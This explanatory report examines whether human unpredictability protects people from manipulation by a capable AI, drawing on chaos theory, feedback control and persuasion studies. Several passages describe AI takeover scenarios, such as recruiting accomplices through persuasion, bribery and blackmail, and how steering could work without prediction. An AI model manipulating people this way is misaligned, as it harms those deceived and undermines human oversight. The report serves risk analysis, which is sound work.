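# Does human irrationality protect people from manipulation by a capable AI?

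## What is the dispute about, and what would count as reliable manipulation?

Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, pressure or exploited weakness rather than by giving a person good reasons. Since large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) became good at conversation, researchers and governments have asked how far a machine could manipulate people. The answer matters to arguments about very capable AI because a program without a body depends on equipment it controls or on people who do what it wants. Many accounts of an AI gaining power therefore assume that it could manipulate people more or less at will. The dispute is over whether people's moodiness, inconsistency and obstinacy would hinder a manipulator or help it.

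### Friction and "hackable animals"

Adam Elkus makes the case for human resistance in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), an essay in The New Atlantis. Elkus criticizes a scenario from the science writer Stuart Ritchie, in which a disembodied AI recruits accomplices through persuasion, bribery and blackmail until it can hold the world's governments to ransom. Elkus observes that only the humans run into difficulties in such stories. The machine never meets friction, the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for whatever obstructs a plan, such as faulty information, breakdowns and, above all, other people. Elkus writes that people's minds "are always going to be unpredictable, unknowable, and uncontrollable to some significant extent".

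Elkus has two main cases. The first is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely alone and needed to know who would collaborate and who would fight. Informants, spies and senior officers told their superiors what they wanted to hear, so the plan rested on badly wrong beliefs about Ukrainian resistance. The second is the Covid-19 pandemic, when American public health bodies had enormous human and computing resources but failed to get the public to wear masks, a task Elkus considers trivial compared with a hostile takeover of humanity. He adds smaller examples of people manipulating machines. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trigger price surges in the software that managed them, and fake users produce so many fake clicks that a machine studying people through online data would partly be studying forgeries.

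The Putin case is weaker evidence than it looks. Putin planned badly because his own side misled him, which is a good reason to doubt isolated masterminds but is barely relevant to a manipulator that talks to its targets directly and sees how they respond. Masking is a more relevant case, but it sets a very high standard for success, since officials wanted nearly everyone to comply for months. Ritchie's villain needs much less; in Elkus's own retelling, "Not all targets succumb, but enough do". Elkus concedes that his objections do not "decisively refute" the takeover scenarios. He objects that their inventors let human unreasonableness help the machine but never hinder it. That is fair, though it leaves open whether unreasonableness would more often help or hinder.

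The historian Yuval Noah Harari takes the opposing view. In a speech at Davos, published by the World Economic Forum as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), he said that "we are now hackable animals". He expressed the danger as a formula, B × C × D = AHH!, meaning that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data gives the ability to hack humans. On his account, the Gestapo and the KGB did not have enough of any of the three, but whoever does will know a person's politics, fears and mental weaknesses better than the person does, and can do this "not just to me, but to everyone".

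The formula has no units, and it doesn't show how much of each ingredient would be enough. More seriously, Harari moves within one sentence from predicting people's decisions to manipulating them, as though anyone who could do the first could do the second. His examples are also uneven. Someone in San Francisco or Beijing who knew the secrets of every politician, judge and journalist in a country would have material for blackmail, but only against a limited number of named people. In another example, a future North Korea uses biometric bracelets to detect citizens' anger from their blood pressure and sends them to the gulag, which is surveillance followed by force and doesn't change anyone's mind. The philosopher Fay Niker has criticised the hacking metaphor itself.

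### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. Coercion removes options or attaches a penalty so heavy that refusing would be unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by the philosopher Robert Noggle in 2026) includes an example from the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King that distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. A patient needs a drug. If the doctor explains what the drug does and the patient comes to agree, she has used rational persuasion, which means persuading by good reasons. If she makes clear that a refusal will upset her, and the intimidated patient gives in to stay on good terms, she has manipulated him. If she threatens to withhold all his other treatment,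 she is coercing him.

Definitions of manipulation differ slightly. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) treats it as one of many ways of influencing behaviour, alongside coercion and rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, treats it as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats influence as manipulative when the target lacks full awareness or understanding of it, and adds that researchers disagree about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence in practice.

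The disagreement goes back to philosophers, whose theories Noggle's article sorts into families. Some hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for instance, define it as hidden influence, which covers subliminal messages but not nagging and guilt trips, whose victims usually know what is going on. Others hold that the manipulator tricks someone into adopting a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago does with Othello. This doesn't easily cover nagging either. A third group defines manipulation as pressure that is stronger than argument but weaker than coercion. This fits nagging but not Iago's trickery. In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas by defining manipulation as either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers the cases but doesn't explain why they belong together. Noggle now proposes that all manipulation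 works by inducing a mistake, and that under pressure the mistake is akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will succeed and offers the metaphor of "mechanification", operating a person like a mechanism.

Rudinow's either/or definition is good enough for asking how often manipulation works, because it covers both lies and guilt trips and does not require that manipulation succeed. Cohen's metaphor needs more care because it describes how a manipulator treats someone, and a person treated as a mechanism may not respond like one. Several of the theories also assume that people have a settled will for the manipulator to subvert, which is a problem if people's preferences are unstable.

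Whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it works, and Akbulut and colleagues measured both. Across nine studies with 10,101 people, participants either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a covert goal, or read one-sided information cards. Some versions of the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of those versions' responses contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% for versions given only the goal. Both kinds of version changed beliefs more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds in how many people changed their minds about a policy or agreed to act. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, though the model may have used them more when a conversation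 was already going badly. Most experiments measure what this report will call steering, which means shifting someone's behaviour towards a chosen target, by honest means or otherwise.

### What an AI might be trying to achieve

Harari's verb "hack" can mean several things. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong separated three of them in *Hacking humans* (2017), a LessWrong post. An AI might get a person to take one specific action by persuasion, trickery or force. It might change the person's values, so that they prefer different outcomes. Or it might overwhelm the person's independence and make them "a weak subagent of the AI". A false invoice may be enough to get a bank clerk to make one transfer. Making her sincerely want the AI to control the bank's money would take more, and making her do whatever it asks from then on would take more still.

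Armstrong drew the distinction because he was working on a safety scheme that used humans as a channel for truthful information. He thought that, with reasonable precautions, the scheme could survive an AI that got people to take single actions or changed their values, but not one that overwhelmed them completely. Philosophers who write about free will imagine a similar extreme, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states by neurosurgery or supernatural means. Noggle calls this "global manipulation" to distinguish it from the ordinary kind. Evidence about one kind of manipulation does not carry over to another. Elkus ends his essay with an imagined machine that runs simulations and decides that mastering humanity is not worth the trouble, but even if he is right about that machine, a fraudster who wants one bank transfer can succeed.

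In the discussion under his post, Armstrong also proposed a test for the top of the scale. If an AI working under certain restrictions could convince any human of any belief, then the restrictions do not contain its power, and its persuasion is unlikely to track the truth. He noted that an AI could be dangerous without this ability. People condemn twenty days of sleeplessness and repetition as brainwashing but tolerate a quiet twenty-minute chat. Armstrong worried that an AI might achieve with the chat what humans can achieve only with brainwashing.

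### What "irrational" means

Decision theorists measure irrationality against a benchmark, the coherent utility maximiser. This agent gives every outcome a fixed number that reflects how much it prefers that outcome. To value an uncertain option, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It always takes the option with the highest total. If a holiday is worth 10 to the agent, a weekend at home 4 and a weekend at work 0, then a coin toss between the holiday and work is worth 5. The agent will therefore always prefer the toss to staying at home, however anyone words the offer.

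People fall short of this in at least two ways, through noise and bias. Noise is random variation in a person's choices when the situation is the same. For example, a patient might hear the same facts in the same words on Monday and Thursday but agree to an operation only on Monday. Bias is a systematic departure from the benchmark in a predictable direction. Noggle cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die, although both statements describe the same odds.

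Bias and noise can be present at once. Suppose that 70 patients in 100 accept an operation under the survival wording and 55 in 100 accept it under the mortality wording. The surgeon may be unable to predict what the next patient will decide, but she can still expect about fifteen more acceptances per hundred patients if she uses the survival wording. "People are irrational" is too coarse a premise for either side, because a large amount of noise does not rule out a bias that a manipulator can use.

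Even perfect coherence would not protect an agent from lies. If someone secretly swaps the labels on two bottles, one of which contains poison, a coherent utility maximiser will reason correctly from the false label and drink the poison.

### Reliable at what?

Reliability is how often an attempt at steering succeeds, and a reliability figure means little unless the target, the number of attempts and the period are known. Elkus and Harari both switch between targets, and official definitions also cover more than one. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes a definition from the European Union's work on general-purpose AI in which harmful manipulation targets "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", although manipulating a population is a very different task from manipulating a decision-maker. Google DeepMind (2025) set a danger threshold for models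 that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, a phrase that fits several targets equally well.

The hardest goal to achieve in a single attempt is to get one named person to do one thing, such as getting a particular official to sign a particular order this week. Noise matters most here because it can't average out across many people.

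Shifting the average of a population is different from reliably manipulating an individual, and most experiments report the average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a study of political issues with 76,977 participants, in which conversation with an AI moved agreement by an average of 12 percentage points. Everyone could have moved by 12 points, or a few people could have moved a long way while the rest stayed put, so the average doesn't show how often the AI would succeed with any individual.

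Often a manipulator needs to succeed with only one person out of many. A fraudulent email that deceives one clerk in a hundred will very likely fail against a particular clerk, but if it is sent to five hundred clerks, it will deceive five on average. The manipulator in Ritchie's scenario also needs only one success, so the failure of mask campaigns is a poor test of that scenario.

The last case is one person over a long time, such as a head of government who consults the same AI adviser every day. More time helps the manipulator if a single lapse by the target is enough, because each conversation is another chance. But more time hurts if the manipulator needs unbroken obedience. With a 99% chance of success each day, and days independent of one another, it would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of getting through a year without a failure.

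The success of manipulation depends on the setting as well as the target. Akbulut and colleagues found their model most effective on financial choices and least effective on health, and results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A success rate from one country and one topic therefore doesn't show how vulnerable people are to manipulation in general.

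### The premises of the resistance claim

The claim that irrationality protects people bundles together five premises. Few writers defend all of them, and each needs its own evidence.

- People are unpredictable. Elkus claims this only "to some significant extent", and the extent depends on the question. One patient's decision may be anyone's guess while the share of patients who will agree is not.
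- What is unpredictable cannot be steered. Some writers rest this on chaos theory, in which tiny differences grow until forecasts fail. Harari relies on a similar link between prediction and control from the other side, so he too has a problem if a manipulator can do without forecasts.
- Inconsistency leaves nothing to exploit. The thought is that a manipulator needs to know what someone wants, and that a person with no settled wants offers no handle. Harari's side would reply that a regular pattern of inconsistency is itself a handle.
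- Stubbornness blocks influence. This sits badly with the premise that people are unpredictable, because someone who always refuses is very easy to predict. Refusing one source can also go with trusting another, and some of the people who ignored health officials about masks may have been following somebody else's advice.
- Bodies and social ties anchor people. A person has habits, physical needs, and friends who notice when something is wrong, and a conversation with a machine may reach none of these. But ties can pull both ways: Noggle's list of everyday manipulative tactics includes convincing someone that her friends will scorn or reject her if she makes the wrong choice.

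## Does a person have to be predictable to be steered?

Some unpredictable systems can still be steered, and physicists have published methods for steering chaotic ones since 1990. This undermines the best scientific case for human resistance to manipulation, which uses chaos theory to argue that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, so nobody can steer it. The physics behind the claim of unpredictability is sound, although it is unclear how much of it applies to ordinary thinking.

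### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting point grow exponentially and soon lead to quite different outcomes. Forecasts fail even if the system's rules involve no randomness, because nobody can measure the starting point perfectly.

Heninger (2023) wrote *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He imagines a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least a distance L of 5 cm from the others. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d, the ball strikes the disk at an angle that is off by at least d/R, because the disk is curved. The bounce doubles that angular error, and by the time the ball has crossed the 5 cm to the next disk, its path is off by at least 2L/R times d, or 5d. After twelve bounces, the error has grown by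 a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom has become 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one.

Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, because the error grows about fivefold with each bounce and 5⁴ is 625. Heninger and Johnson (2023) make the general point in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that reducing the initial uncertainty extends predictions only logarithmically. They conclude that some predictions would have a limit even for an unlimited intelligence.

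The Lyapunov time, the usual measure of how fast a forecast becomes unreliable, is the time a small uncertainty takes to grow by a fixed factor. Mathematicians normally use a factor of about 2.7, while AI Impacts gives its figures for the brain as doubling times. In Heninger's pinball game, the uncertainty doubles in less than half a bounce.

Some systems may be even harder to predict than pinball. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains an idea that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. Errors about small eddies in the air grow faster than errors about clouds, which grow faster than errors about whole storms. Suppose a weather model gives good forecasts for seven days. Doubling its resolution might add three and a half days, and doubling it again less than two more. Even infinitely fine resolution would extend the forecast to only fourteen days.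 Palmer notes that no one knows whether the equations of fluid flow strictly have such a limit. If brains had one, better measurements could not extend a forecast beyond it.

Machine learning has done surprisingly well on simpler chaotic systems. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems with few variables, and the best stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. The blog post *How chaotic is chaos?* disputes such claims, arguing that beyond about one Lyapunov time a forecast is effectively a random sample of what the system might do. The disagreement hardly matters for a brain if its Lyapunov time is less than a second, because even two dozen Lyapunov times would then last less than half a minute.

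### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts' review *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds that both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour are possible at almost every scale, from single neurons to the whole brain. Uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds in a network of guinea pig neurons, and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in recordings of the whole brain during an epileptic seizure. Even if it doubled only every 0.5 seconds, an error would grow about a thousandfold in five seconds.

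The evidence about healthy thinking is weaker. The clearest whole-brain figures come from seizures, and researchers disagree about whether ordinary EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head, show chaos or some kind of noise. But noise would also make prediction harder, so the case for unpredictability doesn't depend entirely on which side is right.

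AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies chaos theory to manipulation. It considers a superintelligence that runs a computer copy of a person's brain, detailed enough to react as the person would. The superintelligence could try thousands of messages on the copy and send the person whichever worked best. But where the brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original in about a second, and a message that worked on the copy might do nothing to the person. AI Impacts thinks chaos also makes adversarial attacks on people less likely, because it is harder to tune an image or text to set off a particular response when the precise response is unpredictable. Chaos theory therefore suggests that people are "less hackable than we might otherwise have thought". AI Impacts offers these arguments as a starting point for discussion,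 not as conclusions.

The argument is strong against that one method, and also against a kind of story that AI Impacts mentions, in which an AI says something to its keeper, the keeper uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, and a long chain of events ends in factories that can kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless because the AI has to foresee every step from the start and cannot correct anything on the way.

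Most manipulators don't rely on emulation, and AI Impacts itself describes an alternative. For forecasts more than about ten days ahead, averages of past weather beat the most detailed simulation. Rules of thumb about people may likewise beat a neuron-by-neuron model. AI Impacts takes this as a reason to think manipulation might be harder, but a manipulator can still use a rule of thumb, much as a farmer can use climate averages to decide when to plant. AI Impacts also allows that better rules than today's may exist.

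### The claim that no model could be good enough

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, go much further. They argue that a machine with human-level general intelligence would need a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what that system will do. They say such models are impossible for complex systems like the brain, so the machine is impossible too. They add that runaway growth in machine intelligence would at first need human help, so a machine would have to persuade people in pursuit of very complex goals, which they think only a machine with human-level general intelligence could do.

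Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, counts seven features in Landgrebe and Smith's account of a complex system. These include that the system is chaotic, that its parts change over time, that its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and that averages over its possible states do not reveal its future course. The last feature would make manipulation harder. Someone who can't forecast one person's behaviour might fall back on statistics about people in general, but that fails too if the statistics keep changing unpredictably. AI Impacts raises the possibility that the brain's statistics change in this way, but declines to make strong claims about it.

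The philosopher Jonathan Simon doubts several parts of the argument. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people cope with complex systems such as the weather, but that a machine could do so only with a model more accurate than any that could exist. Simon questions whether people do cope with hurricanes. Their best tools are imperfect computer models. If those models are enough for coping, a machine can use them too, and if not, people can't cope either. He also thinks the amount of chaos in a healthy brain is debatable.

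His other main objection concerns the meaning of "emulation". Simulating a realistic hurricane is much easier than predicting exactly where a particular hurricane will hit land. Landgrebe and Smith's premises would at most rule out an exact copy of a particular brain. The same distinction applies to manipulation. An AI would need an exact copy to test messages on a simulation of one particular official, but it could rehearse a sales pitch on simulated customers who behaved roughly as real customers do.

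In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) challenges Landgrebe and Smith's claim of impossibility by separating what nobody currently knows how to do from what logic rules out. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second kind of impossibility and compare it to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians have proved that no program can do this. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book, only a survey of existing methods and an appeal to the pessimism of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

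Rapaport also questions whether anybody needs a complete model. Human drivers get through traffic while understanding only a little of it, and a complete model would overwhelm its user with detail. For manipulation, this is the stronger reply, because a con can work even when the con artist has only a crude model of the victim.

Later evidence also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claims about language. They devote a chapter to why machines will not master it, and argue that conversation machines are "doomed to fail", but the large study of political conversations described earlier found that talking with an AI shifts people's views. Exact emulation of a brain may well be impossible, but machines can evidently persuade people without it.

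### Steering without a forecast

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though the game is so unpredictable. Heninger's explanation is that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, bring it under control and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. He argues that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently.

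In a discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that control usually means avoiding trouble, and that Heninger had proved a limit on forecasting an unattended ball, which has no bearing on how well anyone can play. A later reviewer accepted the mathematics but rejected the inference, quoting the blogger Gwern's remark that professionals can go for days without losing a ball.

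The general technique is feedback control, which means repeatedly observing a system and correcting each deviation, without predicting the system's whole future. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when the room gets cold, without having to predict who will open a window.

Feedback can control chaotic systems too. A chaotic system typically contains many regular, repeating motions, but they are unstable, so the system stays near one only briefly before moving away. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed adjustments to a single setting can hold the system to any one of a large number of these motions. A controller can work out what it needs from observations, without having the system's equations in advance. Experimenters soon used the method to switch a physical system between two different motions at will.

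The logistic map, a one-line formula that ecologists have used as a toy model of animal populations, is simple enough to show each step:

x′ = r x(1 − x)

Here x is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum, x′ is next year's, and r sets the growth rate. At r = 3.9 the map is chaotic, with a balance point at x = 2.9/3.9, or about 0.744, where next year's population equals this year's. The slope of the formula at that point is 2 − r, or −1.9, so each step makes a small deviation 1.9 times larger and moves it to the other side of the balance point. At that rate an error of 0.01 grows to 0.47 after six steps and 0.89 after seven, which is about the whole range of x.

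The controller can now adjust r. Near the balance point, a small increase in r raises x′ by about 0.191 times that increase, because x(1 − x) is about 0.191 there. Cancelling a deviation d requires a change of 1.9d in x′, so the controller must change r by 9.97d. For a deviation of 0.01, it raises r by about 0.10, or 2.6%. This brings the system back to the balance point in one step, except for a much smaller error. In the table, the controller measures x before each step and resets r accordingly.

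| Step | x with r fixed at 3.9 | x with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.779 | 0.744 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.744 |
| 4 | 0.860 | 0.744 |
| 5 | 0.469 | 0.744 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.744 |
| 7 | 0.109 | 0.744 |

The controller forecasts only one step ahead, and its model of the system can be rough. Any correction between about half and one and a half times the ideal size still shrinks the error at each step. The controller also works when there are small random disturbances. If an unpredictable disturbance shifts x by up to 0.005 at every step, the controller cancels each shift before it grows, and x stays within about 0.005 of the target.

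The method has limits. A correction in the wrong direction is worse than none, because the error then grows by a factor of 3.8 per step instead of 1.9. The controller may also have to leave r unchanged until the system happens to come close to the target, as in *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017), which applies the method to this same map. If r can change by at most 0.1, the system must be within about 0.01 of the target. *Controlling Chaotic Maps by Feedback Control Modulation* (2016) describes the method as very sensitive to noise, mainly when the target is a long repeating cycle.

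Small corrections are also enough only when the target is already one of the system's balance points. Holding x at 0.6 would mean cutting r to 2.5, a 36% change, which is large enough to end the chaos. If people are at all similar, a manipulator will find it much easier to get someone to do something they sometimes do anyway than to make them act completely out of character.

Sensitivity to small changes makes a system hard to forecast, but it can help someone steer it. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used this sensitivity to bring chaotic systems quickly to a chosen state with small nudges, even with noise present. However, their method applied to systems that can be described by a map with roughly one variable, and a brain is far more complex.

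### What control requires, and when a brain doesn't allow it

A controller needs to observe the system, have an input that moves it in a known direction, and act before errors grow too large. In the logistic map, if a controller could act only at every fifth step, an error of 0.01 would grow to about 0.25 between actions, and its small correction would be useless. Some prediction can make up for slowness, though. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) handles systems that move too fast for the ordinary method by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead. A commenter in the *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* discussion more generally treats speed, good prediction and powerful interventions as substitutes for one another, giving the example of a fusion reactor, in which fast and fairly simple control systems contain a violently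 chaotic plasma.

AI Impacts accepts that "even if humans are not predictable, we might still be controllable." For this to work, the controller must be able to introduce the same kind of disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and do so faster than the Lyapunov time.

Whether a brain meets the first condition depends on where its disturbances come from. If chaos amplifies the random jostling of atoms through proteins and neurons up to behaviour, a controller would have to make corrections at the scale of atoms, inside the skull, which nobody can do by talking. If the jostling instead averages out at some level in between, perhaps the firing of neurons, the important disturbances would come from outside, as sights, sounds and other people's remarks, and an outsider could supply those. AI Impacts thinks the first possibility is likely for at least some important part of the brain in some circumstances,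 but admits that an unbroken chain from atoms to behaviour is hard to demonstrate.

The second condition looks harder for the manipulator to meet. Corrections would have to arrive more than once a second, but a person takes several seconds just to read a message. AI Impacts concludes that "Completely predicting or controlling the dynamics of a human brain is not possible."

### A brain or a decision

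That conclusion is probably right, but it concerns complete control. A thermostat couldn't put every air molecule in a particular place, but it can still control the temperature because a huge number of arrangements of molecules have the same temperature.

Most manipulation resembles the thermostat's task. The exact pattern of firing in the bank clerk's brain as she reads the false invoice may be unrepeatable and impossible to predict, but the fraudster cares only whether she pays. If she writes back to ask why there is no purchase order, the fraudster can observe her doubt and correct for it by sending a forged one. Her suspicion probably rises and falls over minutes or days rather than milliseconds, so a reply within the hour may be quick enough, even if the Lyapunov time of her neurons is far shorter.

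AI Impacts describes two experiments in which outside signals had regular effects on chaotic nerve tissue. When researchers flashed a light at the retina fewer than nine times a second, it responded the same way to every flash. Above nine flashes a second the response repeated only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen it became chaotic. So the researchers could move the retina into or out of chaos by changing the flash rate. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but a learned smell makes its activity regular, with a different rhythm for each smell. Neither experiment involves a decision, and sense organs exist to respond to outside signals. But the experiments show that an ordinary sight or smell can have a repeatable effect on a chaotic system without access to its microscopic details.

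Coarse states can also be steadier than the details beneath them. A chaotic system of three equations that Lorenz published in 1963 circles in one of two regions and switches between them at irregular times. Palmer reports that adding random noise makes it stay in each region longer, because noise disrupts the narrow passages through which it switches. Forecasts also stay accurate for a long time from some starting states and fail almost at once from others. A person who has firmly made up their mind may likewise be predictable for longer than someone who is wavering.

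Unpredictability does hinder a manipulator when the target is wavering. If the clerk is evenly torn, a tiny event in her brain could decide the matter, and the fraudster can only improve the odds. As with noise, this matters most when the fraudster has only one target and one attempt. A manipulator can reduce the problem by choosing more predictable victims, such as people who have paid similar invoices before, just as the pinball professionals avoid the unpredictable parts of the table. AI Impacts itself observes that anyone who makes plans has a reason to reduce the chaos around them.

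People can fail to supply what a controller needs through secrecy or contrariness, which have nothing to do with chaos. A target may hide their doubts, so that the manipulator corrects for the wrong thing, or may react to pressure by pulling away, which is equivalent to adjusting r in the wrong direction. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear or guilt correlated with smaller changes in belief, which would fit this, though the correlation has other explanations.

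### People already influence one another

The simplest objection to the argument from chaos is that teachers, advertisers and doctors already steer people whose brains they cannot predict. Doctors can sway patients, for example, by quoting a treatment's survival rate instead of its death rate, which requires no model of anyone's neurons.

AI Impacts anticipates the objection and offers three reasons why people can predict one another as well as they do. The relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at the time. The chaos may have stable statistics. And people have brains of the same design, so they can put themselves in another person's place. The first two would help a machine as much as a person, so only the third gives people an advantage. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a machine can make up for it by learning from records of human behaviour.

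Chaos theory doesn't establish a more modest version of the argument, that people can influence one another but are already near the limit, so greater intelligence would add little. This may still be true, and AI Impacts finds it plausible that the ceiling is fairly low. It suggests comparing the ceiling with the most effective human brainwashing, but had not done so. Heninger could calculate a limit of twelve bounces because he knew the size of the disks, the distance between them and how fast errors grow. Neither he nor AI Impacts has a comparable figure for how long a person's willingness to say yes stays predictable, or for how far a few well-chosen replies could shift it.

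## Is human inconsistency random, or does it follow patterns?

Human inconsistency is partly random and partly patterned, and researchers can measure the two parts separately. Randomness reduces a manipulator's influence on most people, but the manipulator can target their biases. Language models can now predict many of a person's survey answers, but they do much worse on choices that involve real money. Exploiting known biases also changes behavior less than early research suggested, except when a designer is willing to deceive or obstruct people.

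### Noise and bias as quantities

Economists and psychologists often describe a choice between two options with the logistic choice rule:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−bV))

P is the probability that a person picks the first option, V is how much better that option seems to them, and b is how consistently their choices follow V. If b is zero, the person chooses at random. If b is very large, they nearly always take whichever option seems better, as a coherent utility maximiser would.

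A manipulator can raise V, perhaps with a flattering description or a false deadline. The table shows how a one-unit increase in V affects people with different starting attitudes.

| Attitude before the push | Consistent person (b = 1) | Noisy person (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided (V = 0) | 50% → 73% | 50% → 55% |
| Clearly in favour (V = 2.94) | 95% → 98% | 64% → 69% |
| Firmly against (V = −5) | 0.7% → 1.8% | 27% → 31% |

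Noise protects an undecided person quite well. Raising their chance of saying yes from 50% to 95% takes a push of about 3 units if they are consistent and about 15 if they are noisy. But noise doesn't protect someone who is firmly against the option. With no push, they take it about a quarter of the time if they are noisy and almost never if they are consistent.

A bias adds a fixed amount to V for a reason that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of an offer. In the earlier surgeon example, the survival wording raised acceptance from 55% to 70%. If the patients are all alike and b is 1, that wording adds about 0.65 units to V.

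Biases can also differ from person to person. If the survival wording added 0.65 units for half the patients and subtracted 0.65 for the other half, its average effect would be close to zero. A surgeon who could tell the two groups apart could still influence patients' decisions by choosing the wording for each patient.

Researchers can measure noise by asking the same person the same question twice, and bias by changing one irrelevant detail of the question and comparing the answers. But some of what looks like noise may be a pattern that the observer has missed. If a bank clerk checks invoices less carefully on Friday afternoons, an observer who ignores the day of the week will see random lapses and estimate a low b for her. A model that included the day would give a higher estimate, even though the clerk hadn't changed.

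### How well can a model predict someone's next choice?

The broadest attempt to find such patterns is *Centaur*, in which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, also called Centaur, to predict behaviour in psychology experiments. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other tasks. They held out a tenth of the participants for testing.

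Binz and his colleagues scored each model by the probability it had given to the choice that the person then made. They averaged the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower score is better, and a coin toss between two options would score 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the models that psychologists had built for particular tasks scored 0.56, and the original Llama scored 0.58. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. So some of the behaviour that looked like noise under the psychologists' models followed a pattern.

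Centaur's predictions remained accurate when researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets. They were much less accurate for logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover. There, Centaur typically assigned a probability of only 19% to the answer a person chose, compared with 15% for the original Llama. Centaur was also given each participant's earlier choices in an experiment before predicting the next one. A manipulator would have a similar advantage in a long conversation, but not in a first message to a stranger.

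*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that Centaur could serve as a unified theory of the mind but accepts that it predicts some people's decisions well, which is all a manipulator would need it to do.

Researchers can't tell from Centaur's scores alone how much of its remaining error is noise. They also need to know how consistent people are with themselves. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their life story and their views on society. The participants then filled in surveys and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games.

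In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about each participant, but not their answers to the test questions, and told it to answer as that person would. For comparison, they trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to those questions.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the money games (0–1 scale) |
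|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The group's most common answer or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Claude with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The person's own responses two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, Claude's accuracy was about two-thirds of the way from what guessing the most common answer would achieve to people's own consistency. Nearly all of that gain came from personal information, while demographic facts such as age, race and party barely helped. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each two-hour interview transcript, accuracy with the interview alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

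The retest figure of 79.5% is a useful benchmark, but a model could in principle beat it. Suppose someone gives their favoured answer to each yes-or-no question 88% of the time. Their answers in two sessions will agree only about 79% of the time, but a predictor that always picks the favoured answer will be right 88% of the time. Some people also change their minds in two weeks, which lowers agreement but isn't noise.

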